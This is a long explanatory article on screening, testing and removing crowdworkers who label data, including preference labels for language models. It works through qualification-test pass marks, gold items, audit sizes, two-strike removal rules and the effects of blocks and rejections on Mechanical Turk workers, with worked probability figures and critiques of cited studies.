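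| Workers admitted | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 91.3% (194) | 64.5% (40) |
| Masters | 94.4% (24) | 52.8% (26) |
| Passed the easy test | 93.2% (26) | 71.7% (17) |
| Passed the hard test | 96.4% (16) | 76.1% (19) |

On the hard task, Masters did worse than workers chosen with no filter. Giving every image the most common label would have scored 43%, only about ten points below the Masters. On the easy task, always answering "no" would have scored 81%, so the differences in that column are larger than they look.

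Selecting workers who had passed the easy test also improved results on the hard task, and the hard test was the best filter for both tasks. Morinaga and colleagues suggest that the tests may partly measure general diligence. But diligence alone can't explain the Masters' result if the Masters of 2020 were as careful as those of 2024. The Masters had never seen the mounting task, whereas people who had passed its test had practiced on seven images. All the filtered groups were small, so a few confused Masters could also have pulled the score down.

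Hauser and colleagues tested a different kind of badge, membership in CloudResearch's approved group. CloudResearch had sorted about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers into approved and blocked groups, using its own test questions, technical checks and researchers' private lists of people they didn't want back. When asked what they would pay for a soda, 3% of the approved group gave an implausible price, compared with 19% of workers who met the usual minimums (a 95% approval rate and 100 tasks) and 36% of the blocked group. Most of the team worked for CloudResearch, which sells access to the approved group, but the result makes sense because researchers can put someone on a private list without refusing to pay them, so the lists include complaints that approval rates miss.

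### The badly paid work behind a threshold

Many requesters on Mechanical Turk wanted workers to have 5,000 approved tasks, and workers had to get those approvals from requesters who asked for less. Kummerfeld calls this "qualification labour". Workers on Reddit reported taking anywhere from a month to a year to reach 5,000, with a median of 2.25 months. At Kummerfeld's assumed 20 hours a week, that comes to almost 200 hours, or 140 seconds per task. (The paper's abstract calls this full-time effort, but the calculation assumes roughly half-time.)

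An earlier study that Kummerfeld cites put median pay on Mechanical Turk at $2.54 an hour. At that rate, a worker would earn about $500 while completing 5,000 tasks, roughly $900 less than at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Tasks that required some number of past approvals paid a median of $4.14 an hour, still well below the minimum wage. One popular forum guide advised newcomers to put approval milestones ahead of money for their first 1,000 tasks.

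Lowering the threshold to 2,500 would halve the wait. Kummerfeld acknowledges that relying on a strict approval rate instead makes workers more vulnerable to requesters who unfairly reject good work.

Kummerfeld prefers a short trial with a low threshold or none, after which the requester invites only the people who did well. Kummerfeld did not run this process, but Morinaga and colleagues used a similar one, with their tests and invitations, and accuracy on the hard task rose from 64.5% to 76.1%. The trial has to be paid, because otherwise it replaces badly paid work with unpaid work for the people who fail.

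The price of finding a good worker depends on what share of people pass. Kummerfeld paid each worker 60 cents for the coreference task. At the follow-up's pass rate of 65%, a requester would spend 92 cents per good worker, before platform fees. If only a quarter passed, the figure would be $2.40. Either amount is small if the worker then labels hundreds of items, but it may not be worth paying for a job of ten items.

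### What a record shows about judging model outputs

Like approval records, workers' education and knowledge may not predict good labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that neither education nor political knowledge reliably separated better labelers of text from worse ones, although the sample was modest. The time workers spent didn't predict quality either.

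A long record with few rejections shows that a worker finishes tasks and has seldom given requesters a reason to refuse payment. That is a sensible minimum for admission to a test, and a record with many rejections is a warning, since requesters reject so little. But the record doesn't show whether the worker can spot a false claim in a fluent answer, or would apply a particular requester's guidelines, unless earlier requesters checked for those things. Requesters usually can't check for them in preference labels, because there is no answer key. The worker who preferred the rambling mayonnaise answer to the teriyaki marinade had an approval rate of at least 95%, and that session would have counted as one more approval unless the researchers rejected it.

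## How is an allow list built from a qualification test?

A qualification test has workers try a sample of the job, so it can show what their records don't. The requester chooses the sample items, decides the right answers, sets how many a worker must get right, pays people to take the test, and tags those who pass.

Tagging the workers who qualify is the easy part of building an allow list. *Scaling Audio-Visual Quality Assessment Dataset via Crowdsourcing* (2026) used software to tag workers in bulk after their ratings had proved reliable in two trial rounds.

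### Settling the right answers

Researchers usually write the answer key by doing the task themselves and comparing notes. Sometimes they find that the task isn't ready.

Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, collected ratings of how natural chatbot answers sound to native speakers of 47 language varieties. They began with a pilot in five languages that team members spoke, and struggled to agree with each other about whether an answer had the right tone for a particular country. They then rewrote the prompts and guidelines and built a new labeling tool, which they also used to screen more than 1,000 people with test items. Across those five languages, the share of ratings of local tone that fell within one point of each other on a five-point scale rose from 75% to 84%, although it fell from 79% to 71% in Italian. The new guidelines and the screening were introduced together,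 so their effects can't be separated. A test written during the pilot would have graded workers against ratings that the researchers couldn't agree on.

An answer key can also depend on one person. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) graded candidates against the answers of a single expert in each of five subjects. The expert on EU law covered texts in 24 languages and was allowed to use translation tools, so some native speakers may have taken a test whose author read the texts in translation.

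### Who passes with nine out of ten?

Suppose a test has ten pairs of answers, and a worker must pick the better answer in at least nine. If the worker has the same chance p of getting each pair right, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = 10\,p^{9}(1-p) + p^{10}$$

The first term is the probability of nine right answers and one mistake, which can fall on any of the ten pairs. The second is the probability of a perfect score. A worker who guesses has p = 0.5 and passes about 1% of the time. A worker who is right 75% of the time passes about 24% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time passes about 74%.

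So the test keeps out nearly all guessers, but it is less good at separating strong workers from middling ones. Who fills the list then depends on who applies. Take 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 guess, 500 are right 75% of the time and 200 are right 90% of the time. On average, this many would pass:

| Pass mark | Guessers (of 300) | Right 75% of the time (of 500) | Right 90% of the time (of 200) | Strongest group's share of the list |
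|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 10 | 16 | 263 | 186 | 40% |
| 9 out of 10 | 3 | 122 | 147 | 54% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0 | 28 | 70 | 71% |
| 34 out of 40 | 0 | 48 | 180 | 79% |

With a pass mark of nine, the middling group makes up 45% of the list because so many middling workers applied. Everyone on the list scored at least 90% on the test, but together they would get only about 83% of later items right, since some of them passed by luck.

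Requiring a perfect score gives a better list but turns away 130 of the 200 strongest applicants. A longer test with a pass mark of 34 out of 40 admits more of the strongest applicants than a pass mark of nine out of ten, and fewer than half as many middling ones, even though that mark is only 85%.

These figures are rough, since items vary in difficulty and a worker's accuracy varies from day to day. They are still worth calculating before choosing a pass mark, because how well a 90% pass mark separates good workers from poor ones depends on the length of the test.

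### Pay and retakes

Longer tests cost more. At 25 cents an item, giving the ten-item test to all 1,000 applicants costs $2,500, or about $17 for each of the 147 strongest workers who pass. The 40-item test costs $10,000, or about $56 for each of the 180 who pass it.

Requesters can save money by giving everyone a short test and giving the long one only to those who do reasonably well. If applicants must score at least 8 out of 10 on the short test to take the 40-item test, the total cost falls to about $7,150 and the cost per strong worker to under $45. The strongest group would then make up 87% of the list.

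*Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) used roughly this process for a large image-labeling project, with tasks that had unambiguous answers at both stages. Of the 7,765 people who started a five-task training round, 6,477 got at least three tasks right and moved on to an exam. Of those, 5,297 finished all 21 exam tasks, and 1,138 got at least 18 right, about 15% of the people who had started the training.

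The requester decides whether to pay people who fail. For *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of how well models understand social norms, researchers paid 350 Prolific workers $1 each to complete a screening task that involved choosing and writing descriptions of appropriate behavior. A third passed, so screening cost about $3 per admitted worker before platform fees.

A retake has much the same effect as a lower pass mark. If everyone who fails the nine-out-of-ten test gets one more try on new items, the chance of passing rises from 24% to 43% for the middling workers and from 74% to 93% for the strongest. Both groups gain nearly 20 points, but the middling group is larger, so the strongest workers' share of the list drops from 54% to 46%. Reusing the same items is worse, because a worker who learns which answers were wrong can pass without improving.

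### Tests for people who judge model outputs

For InstructGPT, OpenAI needed workers who could handle customers' prompts, some of them toxic, sexual or political. Ouyang and colleagues used four criteria:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, and the researchers measured how often the flags matched their own.
- Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, again for comparison with the researchers' labels.
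- They wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to assemble a team that covered many areas between them.

The cutoffs were 75% agreement on both the flags and the rankings, and an average writing score of 6 out of 7. The researchers treated these cutoffs as soft and used their judgment to make the final choice from anonymized results.

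In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A candidate who matched the researchers that often would have a 54% chance of meeting a 75% cutoff, which is 15 out of 20. If InstructGPT's comparisons were about as hard, applying that cutoff rigidly would have rejected nearly half of the candidates who were as good as a researcher.

Five students who were building a simulator of human preference labels ranked their applicants instead of setting a pass mark. The students all judged the same set of answer pairs, kept 25 pairs on which most of them agreed, and hired the 16 applicants whose judgments on those pairs matched theirs most often. They paid applicants 25 cents a pair for the test, the same rate as for the real work, plus 50 cents for reading the instructions. Ranking guarantees a full team, but it lets in weak workers if the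 applicants are weak.

Another group trained a chatbot on instructions that a model had written to fit existing web text. To find workers who could compare chatbots' answers, they took 200 prompts from Reddit and Stack Exchange, had a model answer each one twice, and asked four researchers to choose between the answers. Ten pairs on which all four agreed became the test. Workers had to agree with the researchers more than 85% of the time, which meant scoring at least nine out of ten, with "neither" counting as half an agreement. They also had to explain every choice, and the researchers rejected people whose explanations made no sense.

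Of 1,000 applicants, 29 made the allow list. If all 1,000 had picked one of the two answers at random, about 11 would have scored nine or more. Reading the explanations was therefore probably worthwhile, because even a few lucky guessers would matter on such a short list.

Liu and colleagues recruited people on Prolific in 2026 to rate summaries. Each candidate read 20 documents with six summaries apiece and scored every summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, a total of 480 ratings before any real work began. To pass, a candidate's scores had to correlate with an expert's at 0.65 or higher on all four qualities, where 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. Someone who scored every summary one point lower than the expert would still have a correlation of 1, so harsh and generous raters can pass as long as they put the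 summaries in roughly the same order as the expert.

| Test | Items | Answer key | Rule | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Flags, rankings, written replies, a question about expertise | Researchers' own labels and scores | Soft cutoffs of 75%, 75% and 6 out of 7 | About 40 |
| Preference simulator | 25 pairs | Majority of five students | Highest agreement | 16 |
| Web-text chatbot | 10 pairs with explanations | Four researchers, unanimous | Over 85%, sensible explanations | 29 of 1,000 |
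| Liu and colleagues | 20 documents, six summaries each | One expert per subject | Correlation of at least 0.65 on four qualities | 167 of 787 |

Agreement among the raters in Liu and colleagues' study was high, with alphas between 0.70 and 0.84 depending on the subject and the quality. The test was only partly responsible, because the team also sent reminders whenever agreement dropped and excluded people whose ratings drifted from the others'.

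### Unanimous items mostly test attention

Test writers prefer items on which everyone agrees, because failing someone over a matter of taste is hard to defend. But like the clear cases in Scale AI's hidden tests, these items show little about how a worker handles close calls. They mostly catch people who didn't read closely or didn't understand the instructions.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Prolific workers matched labels to quotes. The researchers picked out a few matches on which nearly everyone agreed, such as 13 or 14 people out of 15, and mixed two of them into each worker's batch of 20. They treated these items only as a check of basic understanding.

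The researchers tried to make the ten-pair test harder by removing pairs where the choice was obvious, so that workers would have to read both answers and think. This makes it a better test of careful reading, but it still contains no pair on which the four researchers disagreed.

Such pairs are common in real labeling work, as the MultiPref dataset showed. Some developers deliberately choose close pairs. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) discarded the weaker model-written reports for each question and had people compare the two best, because a model learns less from easy choices. All 16 of their labelers had at least a master's degree.

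Researchers can also agree unanimously on a close call by chance. If four researchers label 100 clear pairs, on which 95% of people would pick the same answer, and 100 toss-ups, they would be unanimous on about 81 of the clear pairs and about 12 of the toss-ups. A ten-item test drawn from the unanimous pairs would contain about one toss-up on average, and a reasonable worker has a 50% chance of getting it wrong. For someone who gives the usual answer to clear pairs 95% of the time, one toss-up lowers the chance of scoring nine or more from 91% to 78%. Requiring a fifth researcher to agree would remove about half of the remaining toss-ups.

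A requester has to look beyond a worker's choice to learn how they handle close calls, because two people can pick different answers for good reasons, or the same answer for a bad one. The written explanations and InstructGPT's delicate prompts both made this possible, but software can't score the responses against a simple key, so someone on the team had to read them all.

### From 200 applicants to 12 workers

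Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, built an allow list of Mechanical Turk workers to judge summaries, then checked whether those workers' judgments were right. Applicants had to be in the US and have more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

The test began with a lesson on six qualities of a good summary, such as whether everything in it comes from the article. Workers restated the instructions in their own words, then rated three summaries yes or no on each quality. The researchers compared these 18 ratings with their own. The last article contained an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

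Of 200 workers, 62 failed the attention check. Another 112 passed it but made more than one mistake, 18 made one mistake, and 8 made none. The 26 workers in the last two groups passed the test. Allowing only one mistake in 18 ratings is harsh, since a worker with a 90% chance of matching the researchers on each rating would still fail more often than not. The pass rate was fairly stable across the four batches of 50 workers, at 10%, 16%, 10% and 16%, and these differences are well within what chance would produce.

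The next stage was an "endurance task" of about an hour, in which people rated ten sets of four summaries from 1 to 10 for how well they captured the important points. Of the 26 people, 19 started it and 12 finished. This stage had no answer key, so everyone who finished joined the list, including one person who had made only one mistake on the earlier test but submitted most of these sets faster than anyone could have read the articles.

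Alpha among the 12 was 0.40, or 0.45 without the person who rushed. Three researchers from outside the project did the same ten sets, and their alpha was only 0.20.

The process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers. This total assumes that all 26 people were paid for the full endurance task, so the true figure may be lower. More than half of the money went on the first test. Workers earned $1 for that test, which the researchers estimated at $2 an hour, far below the US minimum wage. At that rate the test took half an hour, and 174 of the 200 people who took it got no further work.

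### Did the list do better work?

The researchers then gave the 12 workers a new job with 30 sets of summaries. Each set had one reference summary and four candidate summaries of the same article. Workers gave each candidate two scores from 1 to 5, one for how much of its information was also in the reference and one for how much of the reference's information it contained. Eight of the 12 finished within a week.

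For comparison, the researchers opened the same job to workers who met the approval requirements but hadn't taken the test, and hired eight more people through CloudResearch. They also tried to improve the untested workers' labels with MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability from the pattern of all workers' labels. Requesters can set MACE to keep only workers above a chosen score.

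| Workers | Alpha | Sets covered | Workers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 276 untested workers | 0.08 | 30 of 30 | 20 |
| The same, MACE score above 0.5 | 0.38 | 30 of 30 | 2.4 |
| The same, MACE score above 0.6 | 0.47 | 27 of 30 | 1.9 |
| The same, MACE score above 0.7 | 0.75 | 18 of 30 | 1.2 |
| Eight CloudResearch workers | 0.51 | 30 of 30 | 8 |
| Eight workers from the allow list | 0.53 | 30 of 30 | 8 |

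The untested workers agreed hardly more than they would have by chance, despite their near-perfect approval records. Putting workers in groups of five and using each group's median score raised alpha to just 0.19. Keeping only people who took long enough to read the text and did at least three sets changed almost nothing.

At its strictest setting, MACE produced higher agreement than the allow list, but it left 12 of the 30 sets without any labels. Its agreement scores are also flattering, because MACE favors workers who agree with others and the researchers then measured agreement among those workers. The allow list didn't have this advantage, because the researchers chose its members using a different task. But its members had more practice, since they completed all 30 sets while the untested workers completed about two each.

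CloudResearch's ready-made group did nearly as well as the list. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of this job at $27 per worker for their own list, $31 for CloudResearch and $175 for MACE, and concluded that their list was cheaper. But $27 for each of eight workers is $216, which can't include the $514 spent on finding them. Recruitment adds $64 for each of the eight who finished. At a saving of $4 per worker per job, the list would need about 16 jobs of this size to recover that cost against CloudResearch. It recovered the cost much sooner against MACE, because most of the labels bought for MACE are wasted.

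### The workers agreed with each other but not with the experts

To see whether the labels were right, the researchers took 50 of the questions and compared each group's median score with the median score of a group of experts. They used Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores put the items in the same order. They also asked three OpenAI models the same questions. These were the published results:

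| Group | Correlation with experts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Allow list | 0.03 | −0.61 to 0.65 |
| MACE | 0.10 | −0.56 to 0.69 |
| CloudResearch | 0.08 | −0.58 to 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.18 to 0.93 |
| ChatGPT | 0.73 | 0.20 to 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.41 to 0.96 |

The intervals for the workers are so wide that they rule out very little. They are also suspiciously wide for 50 items, and are about what one would expect from ten. The 50 scores printed in the appendix give a correlation of about 0.3 between the workers on the allow list and the experts, with a plausible range from just above zero to a little over 0.5. That is higher than the published figure but still well below GPT-4's correlation with the experts, which is about 0.8 on the same scores.

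Some individual scores are hard to explain. On one question, the candidate summary read "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight", while the reference was about a chief executive who rarely speaks to the press. Raters scored how much of the candidate's information was in the reference. The allow-list workers and the CloudResearch workers both gave a median of 5, meaning all of it, while the experts and GPT-4 gave a 1. On another question, the two summaries differed only in whether red panda cubs had been born "on" or "in" the Isle of Man, and the allow-list workers gave a 2 while the experts gave a 5.

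The experts' alpha was 0.52, almost the same as the allow list's 0.53, but the two groups gave different answers, which agreement within each group couldn't reveal. The workers may have misread the instructions in the same way. The entrance test couldn't have caught this because it didn't involve comparing the information in two summaries. Similarly, in Morinaga and colleagues' work with cattle images, the best filter for the hard task was a test on that task.

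The limits of agreement also show up in a simple formula. If two workers each have a chance p of being right on a two-way item, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Two workers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items, but so do two workers who are each right 10% of the time, perhaps because they misread the question and are answering its opposite. Agreement is a good guide to correctness only when there is reason to think most workers are right.

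Models that agree with human labelers are often accurate too. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a way to decide whether a language model can stand in for human labelers, based on how well its labels agree with theirs. It tests the method with 45 combinations of models and prompts on 300 items with known answers, on which the average person was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. When labelers are that reliable, agreeing with them is nearly the same as being right. On the summaries, where the workers were often wrong by the experts' standard, a model would have had to repeat their mistakes to agree with them.

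Whitehouse and colleagues gave eight models their detailed scoring guidelines but no extra training. The best model matched the human verdict of win, loss or tie on only 59% of answer pairs, so GPT-4's result isn't enough to show that a model can replace the workers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a correctness check to the endurance task. A requester can also check the labels workers produce in the real task, as Luo, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) did for *RiskCueBench*, a collection of videos of car crashes, protests, arson and ship collisions. Experts separately labeled a random sample of the videos and agreed with the Mechanical Turk workers every time on whether a video showed a risk. A requester could use the same check on preference labels to see whether workers share the experts' standards, but the result would be less decisive because experts will often disagree with one another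 on close calls.

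## When should a worker be removed, and what does a block do?

Requesters keep checking workers after admitting them because some are like Ben in the earlier example, who passed the entrance test and then clicked the first answer every time for a week. They can plant gold items, compare a worker's labels with someone else's, show the same item twice, time the work, or ask for written reasons. All of these checks sometimes flag careful workers, and on Mechanical Turk a requester who acted on a false alarm could put a worker's account at risk.

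### Gold items that look like ordinary work

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats gold items as a way to set pay. A company can't see how much care a worker takes, so it pays everyone a base rate and adds a bonus for those who do well enough on n gold items.

If each worker's level of care were fixed, the chance of misjudging someone would fall exponentially as n grew. But workers respond to the test. Someone comfortably above the pass mark can ease off and still expect the bonus, and the more precise the test is, the closer to the mark they can safely go. Near the mark, luck still decides who passes. The paper proves that if the company sets the bonus so that workers choose the level of care it wants, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to

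$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

Going from 25 gold items to 100 divides this by about 2.4. If the decline were exponential and the first 25 items cut the variance by a factor of 10, 100 items would cut it by a factor of 10,000.

The theory also suggests that a gold item should have a clear answer, since even a worker who thinks hard may miss an ambiguous item. It should also look like the rest of the work, so that workers treat it the same way. To find candidates, the researchers run a reward model over the unlabeled pairs and keep those with the most confident predictions. Experts can then check them. The researchers recommend a few tens to a hundred gold items, because workers can game a small set.

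They tried this on Prolific with 90 workers, who each chose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two of the nine were checks, and workers who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 workers, the checks were real gold items. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with a sentence added to the prompt that told them which answer to select. The remaining seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers, measured the quality of each person's work:

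| Type of check | Accuracy of workers who passed both | Accuracy of workers who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Added instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that real gold items are better at separating careful workers from careless ones. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The gaps differ by four points, and with 45 people in each group and seven pairs per person, chance alone could move that difference by ten points in either direction.

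The added instructions had a flaw that may explain some of the difference. In the version the researchers printed, one instruction pointed to the safer answer, so a worker who overlooked it would probably pass anyway. The other pointed to an answer about how to hurt an ex on social media, so a worker who overlooked it but otherwise did the task correctly would fail.

People who missed a real gold item still got 81% of the other pairs right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. One miss is therefore poor evidence that a worker is clicking at random.

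### Close calls are hard to audit

Most preference-labeling tasks have no clear answer, so a requester may ask an expert to relabel a sample of each person's work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from largely the same team, calculates how big that sample must be. It assumes that a worker judges a share η of the items carefully and labels the rest at random.

On three of four public datasets, an auditor would need 100 to 500 labels from each worker to tell careful workers from less careful ones reasonably well. This estimate assumes the best case, in which the auditor knows the exact odds that a careful person would pick each answer. If workers label 1,000 pairs a week and the company reviews them weekly, experts would have to redo a few hundred pairs per worker each week. A company that could afford this could have the experts do the labeling instead, but it would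 still need a way to check their work.

The paper's alternative is to show workers some pairs twice. The chance that a worker gives the same label both times is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a worker who is always careful repeats the same label on 95% of pairs, and one who is careful 80% of the time does so on 86%.

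Suppose an expert audits the same two workers on close calls, where careful people, including the expert, pick the more popular answer 70% of the time. The first worker matches the expert on 58% of pairs and the second on 56.4%. The requester would need about 110 repeated pairs or about 10,000 audited pairs to tell the workers apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

This works only if careless workers guess at random, which Ben doesn't do. He would look perfectly consistent unless the requester swapped the order of the answers the second time, in which case he would contradict himself on every pair. Someone who always picks the longer answer would pass whether or not the order was swapped. Honest workers can also be inconsistent, like the one who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100.

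Comparing workers with one another has the same problem with close calls as an expert audit, and it can also penalize careful workers with unusual tastes. If most workers pick the popular answer 70% of the time and a careful worker picks it 40% of the time, the careful worker will agree with a typical colleague on 46% of pairs, which is less than the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also compare an all-or-nothing bonus with one that rises steadily with the worker's score. Under either bonus, the company loses something because it can't observe care directly, but the loss shrinks as the number of checks, n, grows. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the all-or-nothing bonus and 1/n with the rising one, so going from 25 checks to 100 divides it by about 2.4 and 4, respectively. Removal is also all-or-nothing, so adjusting the bonus is probably a better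 first step for a worker who is doing fairly well.

### Written reasons and timing

Workers' written reasons help with close calls after admission, as in an entrance test. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026) relied heavily on such reasons when they built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Workers earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

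Every worker started with ten training tasks. About 9% of the training tasks were attention tests, in which only one answer was related to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a science essay, for example, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and something about booking a cruise. The team removed anyone who failed two or more attention tests.

It also held back whole groups. Workers trained in queues of 500 from one country and language, and a queue could start the real work only after passing at least 85% of its attention tests. Auditors also read a sample of the queue's written reasons, at least 85% of which needed a rating of medium or high quality.

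In the main phase, workers explained 28% of their choices. The team removed workers who gave two or more low-quality reasons, copied and pasted their reasons, or seemed to have written them with AI. It removed more than 350 people in all, about one for every ten in the dataset, but it mainly responded to poor work by giving more guidance.

Workers' written reasons may have accounted for many of these removals, because there was only about one attention test per person during training, so most people can't have failed two. Workers had to write their reasons in English so that the vendor's managers could audit them, but two thirds of the comparisons were in other languages. A thin explanation from a worker in Brazil may therefore reflect limited English more than a lack of care.

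Software can screen workers' answers before people decide whom to remove. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), Prolific workers judged whether emails and other messages written by AI agents leaked private information. A language model scored every explanation the workers gave, and the researchers reviewed the workers it flagged often. If they agreed that someone's work was poor, they removed that person and all of their labels. The human review was important because each worker did only six items, so the model had very little evidence for flagging anyone.

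Their labeling page also had checks to prevent bad labels. It required explanations of at least 12 words, and it warned workers who saved an item in under 90 seconds or contradicted themselves, for instance by preferring the only answer they had marked as leaking. Workers could override the warnings. Such warnings let honest workers fix a mistake before it counts against them.

The researchers also removed clearly rushed work. Completion time is good evidence of rushing when someone submits faster than anyone could read. Otherwise it is weaker evidence, because a fast worker may just be experienced and a slow one may have left the page open during lunch.

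### How a two-strike rule removes good workers

Suppose a careful worker fails 5% of checks, through tiredness or because the gold item itself is wrong. If the failures are independent, the chance of having failed at least twice after n checks is

$$1 - 0.95^{n} - n(0.05)(0.95)^{n-1}$$

A worker who fails 5% of checks has about a 2% chance of failing at least two of the first five, but the chance rises to 26% after 20 checks and 96% after 100. A requester who removes people after two failures, however long they have worked, will eventually remove nearly everyone. A lower failure rate only delays removal. For someone who fails 1% of checks, the chance reaches 26% after 100 checks instead of 20.

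If the auditors apply Community Alignment's limit of two low-quality reasons as a fixed count, a busy worker is more likely to reach it than an equally careful worker who does less. The median worker made 67 comparisons and so wrote about 19 reasons. The busiest worker completed almost ten times as many conversations as the median, and so had far more chances to write two bad reasons.

A fairer rule looks at the failure rate over a set number of checks. One version starts a new count every 20 checks and acts on four failures within the block. A safer version responds to those four failures by giving the worker 20 new checks, and removes them only if they fail at least four of those too. This table gives the chance that each rule has removed a careful worker who fails 5% of checks:

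| Regular checks taken | Two failures ever | Four failures in a block of 20 | Four in a block, then four of 20 new checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 96% | 8% | 0.1% |

Under the safer rule, a careless worker who fails 40% of checks still has a 97% chance of failing both rounds. Such a worker typically reaches the fourth failure after about ten checks, and the requester can keep their labels out of training from then until the second round ends.

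Most workers are careful, so a small difference in the false-alarm rate changes who gets removed. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 workers, 900 fail 5% of checks and 100 fail 40%. After 20 checks, the two-strike rule has removed about 238 careful workers and all 100 careless ones, so 70% of those removed were careful. Removing workers only after four failures in 20 checks would exclude about 14 careful workers and 98 careless ones.

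These figures are valid only if failures are independent, but a bad gold item makes many good workers fail at once. When several trusted workers miss the same item, the requester should check the answer key before counting the miss against anyone.

### Blocks and exclusion tags on Mechanical Turk

Mechanical Turk gave requesters two ways to exclude a worker. An exclusion tag kept the worker out of only the tasks that checked for it, with no penalty on the worker's account. An account block kept the worker out of all of that requester's current and future tasks. A requester could block up to 100,000 workers through Amazon's programming interface, according to Amazon's *CreateWorkerBlock*.

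A block stopped workers from accepting new tasks, but Amazon's *Block a Worker* explains that they could still submit any work they had accepted before the block. The requester might therefore go on receiving labels from someone they no longer trusted, and had to review or set aside those labels separately.

A block could also affect a worker's standing with other requesters. Moss and Litman, in *The Universal Exclude List*, warn that Amazon might permanently disable an account after several requesters had blocked it. Amazon's *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools*, a post from around 2020, says that Amazon first investigated workers with frequent blocks or rejections, then suspended those it concluded weren't using human intelligence to do the tasks. It also investigated requesters who blocked or rejected unusually often.

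Requesters didn't always know this. In *How to Create a Universal Exclude Worker List*, Robinson recalls blocking some workers in 2012 for inconsistent and poor answers. Workers complained in their forums and gave Robinson low ratings on Turkopticon, a worker-run site where workers rated requesters. Robinson unblocked them, partly to repair both sides' reputations, and now calls blocking "somewhat draconian".

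Robinson, Moss and Litman, all writing for CloudResearch, recommend an exclusion list instead. CloudResearch offers one, the Universal Exclude List, which applies the requester's exclusions to every new study by default. The requester can note a reason beside each name and take people off the list later.

### When requesters share their lists

A private exclusion list affects a worker's access to one requester's tasks, but pooled lists can affect much more. CloudResearch used researchers' private lists when it sorted Mechanical Turk workers into approved and blocked groups, so one researcher's exclusion could help put a worker in a group that many researchers avoided.

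Pooling block lists also combines requesters' mistakes. Suppose a good worker does tasks for ten requesters, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly listing that worker. If one listing is enough to bar someone, the worker has an 18% chance of being barred from all ten. Requiring listings from two requesters lowers this to 1.6%, provided that they judge the worker independently. Their judgments are not independent if one copies the other's list or both use the same faulty gold item.

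### Notice, appeal and pay

Workers need to know why they were blocked before they can respond. On Mechanical Turk, whether they were told depended on which tool the requester used. A requester who blocked someone through the website had to enter a reason, which Amazon sent to the worker. A requester who used the programming interface could also enter a reason, but the worker didn't see it. Amazon's *Unblock a Worker* shows that a requester could undo a mistaken block, with a message to the worker.

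The requester also decided, separately, whether to pay the worker. Amazon told workers in its *FAQs* that it did not decide whether to approve their work. A worker who thought a rejection was wrong could write to the requester and wait for a reply, but writing disclosed the worker's name and email address to the requester. The requester owned everything a worker submitted, and the *FAQs* listed no exception for rejected work.

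CloudResearch's *Can I Decline a Worker's Submission Without Rejecting Their Work?* confirms that requesters could not withhold pay without adding a rejection to the worker's record. Paying for the bad work and then adding an exclusion tag therefore harmed the worker least, but at the requester's expense.

Kauffman lists mass rejections, in which a requester rejects a worker's whole output at once, among the problems that workers brought to Turkopticon. A mass rejection could lower a worker's approval rate for months. If a worker has 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections, and one requester with a faulty answer key rejects a batch of 50, the worker's approval rate falls to about 95%. Getting back to 99% takes another 3,950 approved tasks in a row, or about 150 hours at the 140 seconds per task implied by Kummerfeld's figures.

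Workers could also lose their accounts for reasons unrelated to their labels. Kauffman describes suspensions by faulty algorithms, and bans on people who shared an internet address with someone in their household. Turkopticon identified hundreds of suspensions linked to a problem with Amazon Payments, the service through which US workers registered. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work* reported that some of these workers couldn't withdraw money they had earned or get the records they needed for their taxes.

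In its post from around 2020, Amazon promised that workers could appeal suspensions and that a separate investigation would follow. Krista Pawloski, a longtime worker and Turkopticon organizer, told Computer Weekly that a suspension was usually "final". Many suspended workers may therefore have given up without checking whether Amazon had restored their accounts.

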